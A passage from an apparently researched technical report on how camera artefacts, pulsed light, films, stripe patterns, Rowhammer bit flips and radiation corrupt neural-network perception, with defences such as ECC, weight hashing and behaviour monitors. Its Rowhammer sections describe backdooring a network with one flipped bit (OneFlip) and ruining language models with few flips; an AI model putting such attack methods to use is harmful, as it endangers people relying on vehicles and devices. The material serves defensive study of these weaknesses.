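The third weakness is partly in the lens, where bright light bounces between surfaces and creates a faint second image, or ghost. The ghost and the light source are on opposite sides of the optical centre, at equal distances from it. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) had already used such ghosts, together with automatic exposure, to create false objects in ordinary cameras. Ghosts in ordinary cameras tend to take the shape of the aperture, but in a thermal camera they keep the shape of the source, and strong equalisation makes them more visible. A person-shaped lamp produced a false pedestrian in up to 100% of stationary tests. With the camera moving at 2.5 km/h, the rates were 76%, 28% and 24% for the three models,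 and the lamp had to be within about 2 metres.

### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Ordinary cameras have trouble with scenes that are both bright and dark, such as the exit of a tunnel. To handle such scenes, high dynamic range (HDR) imaging takes several exposures in quick succession, for example of 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. The shortest keeps detail in the sky, the longest keeps detail in the shadows, and software merges them all on the assumption that the lighting did not change in between.

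In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) violated this assumption with a pulsed lamp. The light that a pulse adds to an exposure depends on how long the two overlap, so a 50-millisecond exposure may include several pulses while a 0.8-millisecond exposure includes none. The software then has to merge pictures that imply different levels of scene brightness. How it handles the conflict depends on the manufacturer, and the researchers could observe only the finished image.

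They tested seven cameras indoors, with the lamp 2 metres away in a dimly lit room. They repeated each test with a steady light and with random flashing to separate the effect of the pulses from that of bright light in general. The table shows the share of video frames that were at least 80% darker under attack than in each comparison test.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing |
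|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ (no HDR) | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% |

Both comparison lights brightened the room, so the attack darkened the picture less than those comparisons suggest. On the Wyze security camera, the median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 with steady light and 9.0 under attack, only slightly darker than with the lamp off. Still, the picture was unexpectedly dark for a camera with a lamp shining into it, and the Wyze responded by switching on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten repeated trials. The picture from the camera without HDR also lost at least half its brightness in more than a quarter of frames, so HDR merging cannot explain every effect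 of the pulses.

The eighth device was a comma 3X, a camera unit that runs OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The car was parked, with the lamp 3 metres in front of the camera. A traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23.0% of frames, and its contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8%. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, and the main problem for these was glare. Without the attack, OpenPilot displayed a green path on an empty road and a red one when something blocked the road, but under attack it displayed neither.

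Domeke and colleagues showed a damaged picture and a missing line on a screen, which falls far short of demonstrating a collision. They did not observe OpenPilot's internal calculations, so they do not claim that it failed to detect anything. In their simulations, the effect also faded quickly beyond about 10 metres and stayed below roughly 8% in daylight.

### A film over the sensor

In August 2026, a group from Munich presented what they call a perspective-shift attack, which works on both cameras and LiDAR. Laskov's *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (2026) explains that the attacker has to put a particular kind of tape over the sensor. This takes physical contact, but the sensors are on the outside of the car and few drivers check them. Elektronikpraxis' *Autonome Fahrzeuge gegen Cyberangriffe schützen* (2026) reports that an inconspicuous film can be enough to cause a serious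 accident.

Software uses a calibration to convert each pixel's position into a direction, and that calibration holds only if nothing new bends the light on its way into the camera. A film that bent light by one degree would shift the apparent position of an object 50 metres away by almost 0.9 metres, about a quarter of a lane. LiDAR also depends on an accurate direction for each pulse, so replacing the camera with a LiDAR would not remove the problem. Comparing the two sensors might reveal a film on one of them, but might not reveal matching films on both.

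### Stripes and the depth algorithm

In all the attacks so far, the picture is wrong by the time it leaves the camera. A result from the University of Florida involves pictures that look correct. Many robots and some cars judge distance with a stereo camera, which consists of two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

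Z = fB / s,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and s the shift in pixels. With f = 700 and B = 0.12 metres, a shift of 8.4 pixels means a distance of 10 metres.

If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software may match a stripe with the wrong one, because they look alike. A shift of 4.4 pixels would put the object at 19 metres, and a shift of 12.4 would put it at 6.8 metres. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue et al., 2026) used repeating patterns to make obstacles appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer on a commercial stereo camera, the ZED2. The attack worked against two classical algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo with LiDAR. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular self-driving framework. *DepthVanish* similarly used patches of repeated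 texture to mislead an Intel RealSense depth camera.

The stripes are physically present, so the attack changes the scene, not the measurement. The error arises when the algorithm chooses between matches that look equally good. The hardware also contributes, as the team traces the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate the two images. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) adds that a striped fence can cause the same error with no attacker present.

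### How far training can help

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images paired with the right answers, should help with some of these artefacts. The pedestrian in the lamp example is still 5 shades brighter than the road, and a network could learn to notice that difference if the sensor's noise is smaller. There is a hint of this in the thermal study, where one of the three models, YOLOv8, had trained on images with varied brightness and contrast. Its scores declined more gradually as the lamp got hotter. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suspect that the training was the reason, but they did not test its effect separately.

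The usual robustness limits are far too small to cover the distortions that a camera's image processing can produce. A limit of 8 steps out of 255 does not cover a pedestrian whose pixel values drop from 169 to 22. Raising the limit to 150 would not work either, because it would let an attacker replace almost any picture with almost any other. Training would have to target the particular distortions of each camera, which differ between products, as the pulsed-light tests on seven cameras showed. A firmware update could change them again.

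Training a network to ignore false pedestrians is even harder. A network might learn to tell a calibration artefact from a person at night, because the artefact is darker than its surroundings and the person is brighter. On a hot day, however, a road can be warmer than skin, so a real pedestrian also looks dark. A lens ghost is bright, like a person at night. The more an artefact resembles a pedestrian, the more real pedestrians a network will miss if it learns to ignore the artefact.

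### Repairs inside the camera

The camera can often correct the problem itself because it has information the network never receives, such as raw heat levels and separate exposures. For equalisation, Bhupathiraju and colleagues detect the sharp spike that a heat source adds to the pixel counts and leave it out when setting the scale. This reduced the fall in pedestrian detection from 50% to 4%. On 565 images with only natural heat sources, the new method produced nearly the same pictures as the old one.

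The calibration defense stops updating a pixel's offset once the offset has risen for too many images in a row. A person who stood in front of the camera for five minutes triggered this pause for only 3.6 seconds, because people never keep perfectly still. Real drift goes uncorrected during a pause, and each camera model needs its own threshold. To remove ghosts, the software looks for very hot regions and darkens the corresponding spot on the opposite side of the picture. This worked in every test, but if a real pedestrian happens to be opposite a hot exhaust pipe, the software may darken the pedestrian. A lens hood would block many of the reflections that cause ghosts without any software, but it would narrow the camera's view.

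Domeke and colleagues propose a comparable repair for HDR. Their software checks whether one exposure is much brighter or darker than expected and, if so, leaves it out of the merged picture. In 756 simulated night-time cases, it found the corrupted exposure every time and reduced the median brightness error from 60.46% to 12.60%. They corrupted only the longest exposure in each case. Discarding that exposure also loses some of the shadow detail that HDR is meant to capture, and an ordinary change in lighting could trigger the check. The prototype added 109 milliseconds per picture, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 1.8 metres. They had not optimised it for speed, so a version built into the camera's chip would presumably be faster.

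Usually, only the camera's manufacturer can make these changes. Commercial cameras do not give outsiders access to the separate exposures, so a carmaker that buys a finished camera module cannot add the HDR check. For new models, it could instead choose a sensor that captures bright and dark areas at the same moment, which leaves no gap between exposures for an attacker to exploit with a pulse.

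## Bit flips in a model's stored weights

A network's answer depends on its weights as well as on the camera's picture. The weights stay in memory while the device runs, and the network reuses them for every image. A bit flip is a stored 0 that becomes 1, or the reverse, without any program writing to it. Flips can happen by accident, for example through radiation, but researchers have known since 2014 how to cause them with ordinary software. In some networks, a single well-placed flip destroys nearly all of the accuracy.

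### How one row of memory disturbs the next

The main memory of most computers is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which holds each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh each cell, typically every 16 to 64 milliseconds, by restoring its charge before the bit is lost.

The cells form long rows, and the memory has to activate a whole row to read any cell in it. Each activation slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. Normally this does no harm, because the next refresh restores the charge. But if a program activates the same row many thousands of times between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to change its value. Researchers call this Rowhammer. The program doesn't need permission to read or write the neighbouring row, which may belong to someone else's program.

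The number of activations needed to flip a bit has fallen as manufacturers have packed cells closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites measurements of 139,000 for DDR3, an older type of computer memory; 10,000 for its successor, DDR4; and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power memory common in phones and embedded devices. Newer memory has a defence that tracks the most heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers get around it by accessing more.

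### What one flip does to a weight

The damage depends on how the device stores numbers and on which bit flips. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. Its value is normally

± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 15).

The number 0.5 is 1 × 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. If the top bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Most trained weights lie between −1 and 1, where the top exponent bit is always 0, so this flip would make nearly all of them far larger. A flip in the last bit of the fraction turns 0.5 into about 0.5005.

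Quantising weights to 8-bit integers limits the damage from a single bit flip, because no flip can change such an integer by more than 128 steps. An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, and its top bit counts as −128. The number 3 is 00000011. If the top bit flips, it becomes 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125. At a scale of 0.01 per step, the weight goes from 0.03 to −1.25. That is a large error for one weight, but the other weights in the layer may outweigh it. A flip in the scale factor can do more damage, because the scale factor is often a floating-point number and many weights share it.

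### Eight flips on a workstation GPU

Large neural networks usually run on a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does thousands of calculations in parallel and often has its own memory. Lin and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, were the first to cause Rowhammer flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 for workstations and cloud servers. They hammered each of four memory banks for about 30 hours and found eight bits that flipped in total. They found none when they ran the same tests on a server GPU (the A100) and a laptop GPU (the RTX 3080).

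Even eight flips in a card with 48 gigabytes of memory can be harmful, because the same cells flip again when the attacker repeats the hammering. The attacker can therefore find a weak cell in advance and arrange for the victim's weights to be stored there. In the experiment, this placement was possible because a popular memory manager gives freed memory directly to the next program that requests memory.

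The researchers tested the attack on five well-known image classifiers with 16-bit weights, using ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They tried four of the flips on each network and made 50 attempts per flip, which took about half an hour. Each attempt lined up the weak cell with a different, randomly chosen weight. The table shows the worst result of the 50 attempts for two of the flips.

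| Network | Accuracy with no flip | Flip in the top exponent bit | Flip in the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

Random guessing among 1,000 categories would score 0.1%, so one flip left these networks with no useful ability. The table reports the worst of 50 attempts, but on average eight were enough to remove more than 99% of a network's accuracy. The attacker does not need to know the weights, because a few random placements are usually enough to hit a vulnerable one. The attack did not work on networks with 32-bit weights, where no flip hit the top exponent bit, but the researchers expect a longer search to find one that does.

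For the attack to work, the attacker's code must run on the same GPU as the victim's network, which can happen when a cloud company lets customers take turns on one card. The attacker's and victim's data must also share a memory bank, but NVIDIA offers modes that prevent this by giving each customer a separate part of the memory or a whole GPU. Finally, the card's error correction must be off. This is realistic, since *GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud providers that supplied such cards with it off by default.

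### Choosing which bits to flip

GPUHammer carried out an attack on real hardware that researchers had simulated six years earlier. In 2019, Hong, Frigo and colleagues used software to flip the top exponent bit of individual weights. According to Lin and colleagues' summary of the results, almost half the weights were vulnerable, and the worst flips reduced a network's accuracy by up to 99%.

One flip does limited damage to an 8-bit weight, so an attacker who wants to ruin a quantised network has to choose several bits that do a lot of harm together. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) published a method for this called progressive bit search. The attacker calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's errors, as is done in training, and uses this to estimate which bit in each layer would do the most harm. The attacker then tries flipping each of these bits, keeps the most harmful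 flip, and repeats the search on the damaged network. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-known result, in which 13 flips reduced the accuracy of a quantised ResNet-18, an image classifier with 93 million bits of weights, from 69.8% to 0.1%.

This attack requires more from the attacker than GPUHammer does. The attacker needs a copy of the weights for the search, and may have to extract it from a device first. The memory must also have cells that flip in the right direction at the right places. In 2020, DeepHammer showed that the attack works on real hardware, using Rowhammer to flip a chain of chosen bits in quantised networks.

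In 2025, Li, Meng and colleagues described OneFlip, an attack that is harder to notice than one that makes a network get everything wrong. It flips a single bit to give the network a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

One flip could be enough to make a network mislabel a sign. Suppose a weight of 0.75 in the last layer connects an internal feature to the label "speed limit 80". Flipping the lowest exponent bit from 0 to 1 doubles the weight to 1.5. The attacker then designs a sticker that activates this feature far more strongly than ordinary images do. A sign with the sticker gets the label "speed limit 80". The network's accuracy on other signs hardly changes, so a test on ordinary images would probably not reveal the flip.

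Language models are vulnerable too. Rahaman and colleagues cite work in which fewer than ten bit flips ruined Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights that is small enough to run on a phone.

### Why adversarial training does not protect the weights

Adversarial training exposes a network to altered images but not to altered weights, so it gives no reason to expect good answers from a network whose weights have changed.

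The two errors also differ greatly in size. Suppose a weight of 0.5 multiplies a pixel with value 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes the pixel by 8/255 changes the product by about 0.016. Flipping the weight's top exponent bit changes the weight, and therefore the product, from 0.5 to 32,768. The flip affects the processing of every later image, whereas an altered image affects only one answer. The flip also invalidates a robustness certificate, which relies on a limit L calculated from the original weights.

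Developers can flip bits during training so that the network learns to tolerate them. They can also cap the values that pass between layers, so that one huge weight can't dominate the output. Networks with only two possible values per weight resist flips even better but tend to be less accurate. Rahaman and colleagues object that training with flips is less effective when the attacker chooses the bits carefully, and that it cannot detect an attack while the device is running. But unlike most of the defences below, these methods need no new hardware.

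### Error-correcting memory

An error-correcting code (ECC) adds a few check bits to the stored data. Each check bit records whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The memory repeats these checks when it reads the data. Each single-bit flip makes a different combination of checks fail, so the memory can identify the flipped bit and correct it. Two flips produce a combination that matches no single bit, so the memory reports an error that it cannot repair. Three flips can produce the same combination as one flip somewhere else, in which case the memory changes a correct bit and reports that it repaired the error.

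On the A6000, ECC would have corrected all eight GPUHammer flips, since each was the only flip in its row. Lin and colleagues found that ECC uses about 6.5% of the card's memory, reduces its memory bandwidth by up to 12%, and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. NVIDIA recommends turning ECC on, but some GPUs don't have it, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

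*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from a larger Toronto team, then tested how well this protection holds up. The team concentrated the hammering on the rows next to the target and hammered less on the decoy rows used to evade the memory's own defences. With ECC off, the original GPUHammer method produced 22 flips in four banks of an A6000, and the new method produced 57,247. On an A5000, the rate was about 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the GPUHammer study.

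This makes attacks on quantised networks easier. ResNet-18's 93 million bits fill about 12 megabytes. At 16 flips per gigabyte, an area of that size would contain a weak cell about one time in five, while at 377,000 per gigabyte it would contain more than 4,000. The attacker would still have to place the right weights in the right cells, which the GPUThor experiments did not attempt.

The A6000's ECC protects memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and with so many flips, some blocks contain more than ECC can correct. With ECC on, hammering four banks caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, about one an hour, and each forced a reset. It also caused one triple flip, which the card wrongly reported as a corrected error. Lin and colleagues used this triple flip to take full control of the host computer. They also took control using some of the detected errors, because programs could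 keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds before the card shut down, but this worked only on computers with another memory protection switched off.

These tests did not include tampering with a network's weights, although someone with full control of a computer could replace them. Finding suitable flips without setting off an alarm took about four days. Only the A6000 could be tested with ECC on, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards gave no option to enable it. Rahaman and colleagues call ECC ineffective against targeted flips, which seems too strong, because ECC still corrects any single flip and turns most double flips into a crash. It is dangerous for the vision system to crash in a moving car, but the car can detect that failure and respond, which it cannot do with a wrong weight.

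Newer memory has resisted attacks better so far. The GPUThor attack caused no flips on the newer types of card that the team tried. According to Tom's Hardware, another group found flips in most of the 25 cards it tested with GDDR6, the A6000's type of memory, but could not compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7. But *GPUBreach* cites a notice in which NVIDIA suggests that several generations of its GPUs may be affected. A failed attack is also rather weak evidence of safety, because better methods greatly increased the number of flips on the same model of card in about a year.

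### How much carries over to embedded devices

Embedded devices have the physical weakness, since LPDDR4 needed fewer activations to flip a bit than any other memory in the comparison above. Lin and colleagues also mention two successful attacks on phones. Drammer used Rowhammer to gain extra privileges, and Grand Pwning Unit used a phone's built-in graphics processor to flip bits in its low-power memory. Neither attacked a neural network. The claim that Rowhammer could corrupt a model's weights in a phone or car is therefore an inference from two sets of experiments, one showing that bits in low-power memory can be flipped and another showing that flips ruin networks on larger computers.

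Rowhammer requires the attacker's code to run on the device, which is the strongest argument against the threat. A doorbell camera normally runs only its manufacturer's software. Someone who can run other code on it has usually broken in already, and may be able to overwrite the weights without Rowhammer. The attack is more useful against devices that run outside code and rely on the operating system to contain it. Phones do this with apps. A car's entertainment system might do it with a web browser, and researchers have triggered Rowhammer from code on a web page. If that system shares memory chips with the driver-assistance software, the separation between them depends on how well the memory resists bit flips.

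Very small devices often keep their weights in flash storage and on-chip SRAM, which holds each bit in a circuit of transistors instead of a leaking capacitor, so Rowhammer does not apply. Where Rowhammer does apply, the weak cells differ from chip to chip, so an attacker could not find them in one car and reuse the list on every car of that model. Using the GPUHammer method, GPUThor found 22 flips on one card and 658 on another with the same graphics chip.

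Embedded devices have less protection when bits flip. Rahaman and colleagues note that they lack the redundant hardware of larger systems, and a loss of memory and speed that is acceptable in a server may be too much for a battery-powered camera. An attacker with physical access can also disturb the memory with voltage changes or a laser, without running code on the device. Manufacturers may not be looking for these attacks. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists Rowhammer among eleven major attacks on AI but reports no entry for it in MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of such attacks.

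### Checking the weights

The most direct defence is to check that the weights have not changed. The manufacturer calculates a hash, a short number that changes if even one bit of the weights does, and stores it in a protected place. The device recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. Doing this when the weights are loaded closes the gap that secure boot leaves, but it does not detect bits that flip afterwards.

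Servers have the same gap. In October 2026, Eclypsium, which sells security monitoring for AI servers, worked with NVIDIA to show that compromised firmware or system software can alter a chatbot's weights in memory after the usual checks (International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots*, 2026; Geller, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, 2026). NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protection blocks them (何, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, 2026).

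The device has to repeat the check to catch later changes. Suppose the weights take up 100 megabytes and the memory delivers 10 gigabytes per second. Reading all the weights then takes 10 milliseconds, so a check after every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video would take up nearly a third of the time between frames. Checking once a minute would take up almost none of the device's time, but a car at 60 km/h could travel a kilometre with corrupted weights before the next check.

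A hash also treats every flip alike, although most flips in a quantised network are probably harmless. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) argues that integrity checks suit systems that must detect every change, but that a satellite, for example, should not have to stop and restore its network because of a flip that doesn't affect the results.

### Monitoring the network's behaviour

The alternative is to monitor the network's behaviour instead of its weights. BARE-AI, by Rahaman and colleagues, adds counters to the accelerator that record statistics for each layer, such as how many outputs are zero and how widely the values spread. A small detector on the same chip compares these with the patterns of an intact network. If the detector finds an anomaly, the system identifies the layer that has changed most and pulls unusual weights back towards that layer's normal range.

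The detector was right up to 98% of the time for image networks and between 74% and 95% of the time for language models. The repair brought image networks back to nearly their original accuracy but only partly restored language models. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that the monitor adds less than 3% to energy use, less than 4% to chip area and about 10% to the time per inference. An adjustable setting lowers the added time to about 6%. The overhead stays the same however many bits flip, while ECC needs more check bits for each additional flip it should correct. These estimates are based on a circuit design, not a manufactured product. The counters have to be part of the accelerator, so a carmaker cannot add them to cars already on the road.

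TERMon is a simpler monitor for embedded devices. It tracks eight numbers, including the input's average brightness, the largest value in one of the later layers, and the network's confidence in its answer. It raises a flag if any of them leaves the normal range for the predicted label. Sateesan and Dushku built it on a PYNQ-Z2, a small development board with a reconfigurable chip, where each decision took two clock cycles. They tested it with a network trained on CIFAR-10 and simulated the bit flips by changing the stored weights, without hammering any memory.

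TERMon detected flips roughly in proportion to their effect. It reliably detected those that reduced accuracy, and it flagged harmless ones about as often as it flagged an intact network. A single flag is not reliable enough to act on, because at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a camera that processes 30 images a second would produce a false alarm about every three seconds. TERMon therefore combines flags from several images, which works for a corrupted weight because the weight stays corrupted from one image to the next. At the same false-alarm rate, TERMon missed most adversarial images, so a device with this monitor would still need adversarial training.

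Both monitors rely on a corrupted network behaving unusually. A backdoor like OneFlip's would be difficult to detect this way before the trigger appears, because the network behaves almost normally until then. A hash would reveal the flip the next time the device checked its weights.

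## Random faults and the redundancy built to survive them

Bits can also flip without an attack. High-energy particles from space can flip them directly or through the neutrons they produce in the air. Far more of these particles reach an airliner at cruising height than a car on the ground, so aircraft engineers have worked on the problem for decades. Even so, in 2025 it apparently affected aircraft in a way they had not prepared for.

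### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command. The Airbus A320 lost about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of US accident investigations. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The suspected cause was the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), which moves control surfaces on the tail and wings. Each A320 has two. French accident investigators at BEA add in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the dive lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during a switchover between the ELACs.

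Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The alert to airlines, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), traced the weakness to one version of the computer, the ELAC B, running one version of the software, L104. In the worst case, the elevators on the tail could move by themselves far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same computer did not have the problem, so airlines had to go back to the previous version, about three hours of work, before the next flight.

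Around 6,000 aircraft potentially needed the fix, and by 1 December fewer than 100 were still waiting for it. In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the US Federal Aviation Administration counted 2,007 American aircraft of the relevant models and estimated that about 550 of them might need the fix.

The cause is less certain than the announcement suggested. The European regulator EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced an emergency order from November 2025, lists a malfunction of the ELAC as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. Radiation experts also doubted that the Sun was responsible. In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), two professors point out that radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal that day. The Belgian space-weather centre STCE considers a cosmic ray more likely in *Single Event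 Upset*, and explains that Airbus settled on radiation after simulator tests had ruled out the other explanations. The US investigation was still open in May 2026.

A software update could make a computer sensitive to radiation if the new code lacks checks for errors that the hardware doesn't correct. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that airliners generally don't use radiation-hardened chips, which are larger, slower and need more power. Error-correcting memory repairs bit flips in main memory but not in the processor's registers and caches, so the software has to catch some errors. Daniels, a safety engineer, helped to write the landing-gear software for the Airbus A380. That software kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted, and used the good copies to repair a damaged one. Daniels suspects that L104 added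 a function without such copies and without a cross-check by another channel, but presents this as a guess. If it is right, the hardware was already vulnerable and the older software compensated for it.

The ELAC runs conventional software, not AI, but a neural network in the same place would be exposed to the same particles. According to STCE, aircraft memory may have suffered around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte during a solar storm on 11 November 2025. At that rate, the 12 megabytes of weights in a quantised ResNet-18 would have about 0.7 bit flips an hour.

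### Neural networks in particle beams

Natural faults are too rare to study by waiting for them, so researchers put chips in particle beams. Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, tested Google's Coral, a small accelerator that computes with 8-bit integers. The Raspberry Pi controlling the Coral sat outside the neutron beam, at the other end of a two-metre cable. An hour in the beam delivered as many neutrons as about 120,000 years at ground level, and the main tests ran for 241 hours, equivalent to about 30 million years.

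The error rate was high, but most errors changed a layer's output only slightly and did not affect the final detection or classification. If "vehicle" scores 9 and the runner-up scores 3, "vehicle" still has the highest score after an error of 0.2 in either.

Engineers measure such errors in FIT, the number of failures in a billion hours of operation. Rech Junior and colleagues cite earlier tests that found more than 100 FIT in small accelerators. At 100 FIT, a single device would average one error in over 1,100 years, while a million devices running continuously would average one every ten hours.

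Lower precision can make each fault more harmful, but it can also make faults rarer. The Coral study cites a finding that a fault in a 16-bit network is about twice as likely to cause a misdetection as a fault in a 32-bit one, presumably because a shorter number has fewer unimportant bits. But a low-precision design also needs less circuitry, so neutrons have less to hit. *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability* (2024) reports a neutron test on reconfigurable chips in which an 8-bit design completed over six times as many runs without a fault as a 32-bit floating-point design. On that kind of chip, at least, lower precision seems to help overall. The network's design also affects how often it fails. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues ran six vision transformers, a newer type of image network, on the Coral. Adding more attention heads, the main processing units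 in such a network, affected the failure rate much more than making each head larger.

Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying result from a whole small computer in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*. They put a board in a proton beam to see how cheap commercial hardware might behave in space. The board ran Linux and an accelerator, and its low-power memory had no error correction. It classified the same ten CIFAR-10 images in random order, in blocks of 100, and reloaded the accelerator and the weights after every block. The team recorded nine problems. In seven, the program stopped, and the operators had to restart it, reboot the board or, in one case, cut the power. In the other two, the board kept running and gave wrong answers.

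In the longer of these two episodes, the first 61 answers in a block were correct and the remaining 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten images shows a bird. The answers still arrived every 23 or 24 milliseconds, so a watchdog, which restarts a program that stops responding, would not have helped. The system log showed no errors and the power readings looked normal. A memory test at the start of the block had also found nothing, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory. The episode ended with the scheduled reload, which happens every 100 images. The 39 answers took about 0.9 seconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 15 metres. On a device without such frequent reloads, the episode could have lasted much longer.

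All nine problems began while the beam was wide enough to cover both the processor and the memory chip. This suggests that the memory was at fault, but Memon and colleagues do not conclude that, because the wide-beam tests came second, when the board had already absorbed a good deal of radiation.

Counting only wrong answers can make a fragile chip look reliable, because a chip that has crashed gives no answers. Suppose 20 of 100 trials end in a crash and 8 of the other 80 end in a misclassification. The misclassification rate among completed trials is 10%, but 28% of all trials failed. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), a laboratory study that disturbed an Intel accelerator with electromagnetic pulses, therefore reports crashes and lasting faults as well as misclassifications.

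### Chips that miscalculate on their own

Some processors give wrong results with no radiation or attacker involved, usually because of a manufacturing defect or ageing. Engineers call this silent data corruption. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google estimated that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines were defective in this way. One core consistently made the same mistake when encrypting data. It could decrypt its own output correctly, but decrypting that output on any other core produced gibberish.

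In the same year, Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, published *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*. They had traced some missing files to a processor core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The software used the result as a file size, so it treated the files as empty and skipped them.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues ran the same training on healthy machines and on machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. Most of the errors on the faulty machines were small, but they could still lead the model to different final weights, and in some cases the training loss suddenly jumped.

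These results all come from data centres, and how common such defects are in cars or cameras is unclear. Google and Meta found theirs by comparing very large numbers of machines, which the owner of one car cannot do. The results also show why running a calculation twice on the same chip isn't enough. Repetition catches a passing disturbance, but the defective Google core would have produced the same wrong result every time, and the accelerator in the proton beam would probably have output "bird" again.

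### Paired processors and safety standards

Safety processors in cars often contain two identical cores that run the same program in lockstep. The second core typically runs a few clock cycles behind the first, so that a dip in the supply voltage hits the two at different points in the program. A comparator checks their outputs and raises an alarm if they differ. The mismatch doesn't show which core is right, so the system usually has to stop or switch to a backup. Three cores allow a majority vote, and Daniels describes this arrangement as a main protection against radiation in aircraft.

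Lockstep supports only one of the three assumptions behind a robustness result, that the chip computes the function it should. Both cores usually get their picture from the same camera and their weights from the same memory. If the picture or a weight is wrong, both cores will produce the same wrong answer, and comparing their outputs will not reveal the error.

Duplicating an entire computer has a similar limitation if the two are identical. Airbus told airlines to change the software on both ELACs in each affected aircraft because both had the same weakness. Engineers try to avoid shared weaknesses through diversity, for example by using chips from different manufacturers or sensors that work on different physical principles.

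The car industry's main standard for electronic faults, ISO 26262, was first published in 2011. It grades hazards from A to D by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver could control it. For grade D, the target is fewer than 10 dangerous random hardware failures per billion hours, or 10 FIT. An accelerator at 100 FIT could meet this target without further protection only if fewer than one in ten of its errors were dangerous, and a rate close to that limit would use up almost the entire allowance for the braking system. A designer may divide a grade D requirement between two channels of a lower grade, but must show that the channels are sufficiently independent.

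ISO 26262 addresses malfunctioning parts, but not the errors a neural network can make on fault-free hardware, such as missing a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers these errors as well as design mistakes and random hardware faults. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks.

### Multiplying reliabilities

If a device needs all its parts to work, and the parts fail independently, the device's reliability is the product

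R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ.

Suppose the camera, memory, accelerator and brake each have a 0.9999 probability of working throughout a trip. The probability that all four work is 0.9999⁴, or about 0.9996, so a device that needs all four fails about four times as often as any one part. Engineers say such parts are in series.

Parts in parallel do the same job, and the device fails only if all of them do. If two independent channels each fail on 1 trip in 10,000, they fail together on

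0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

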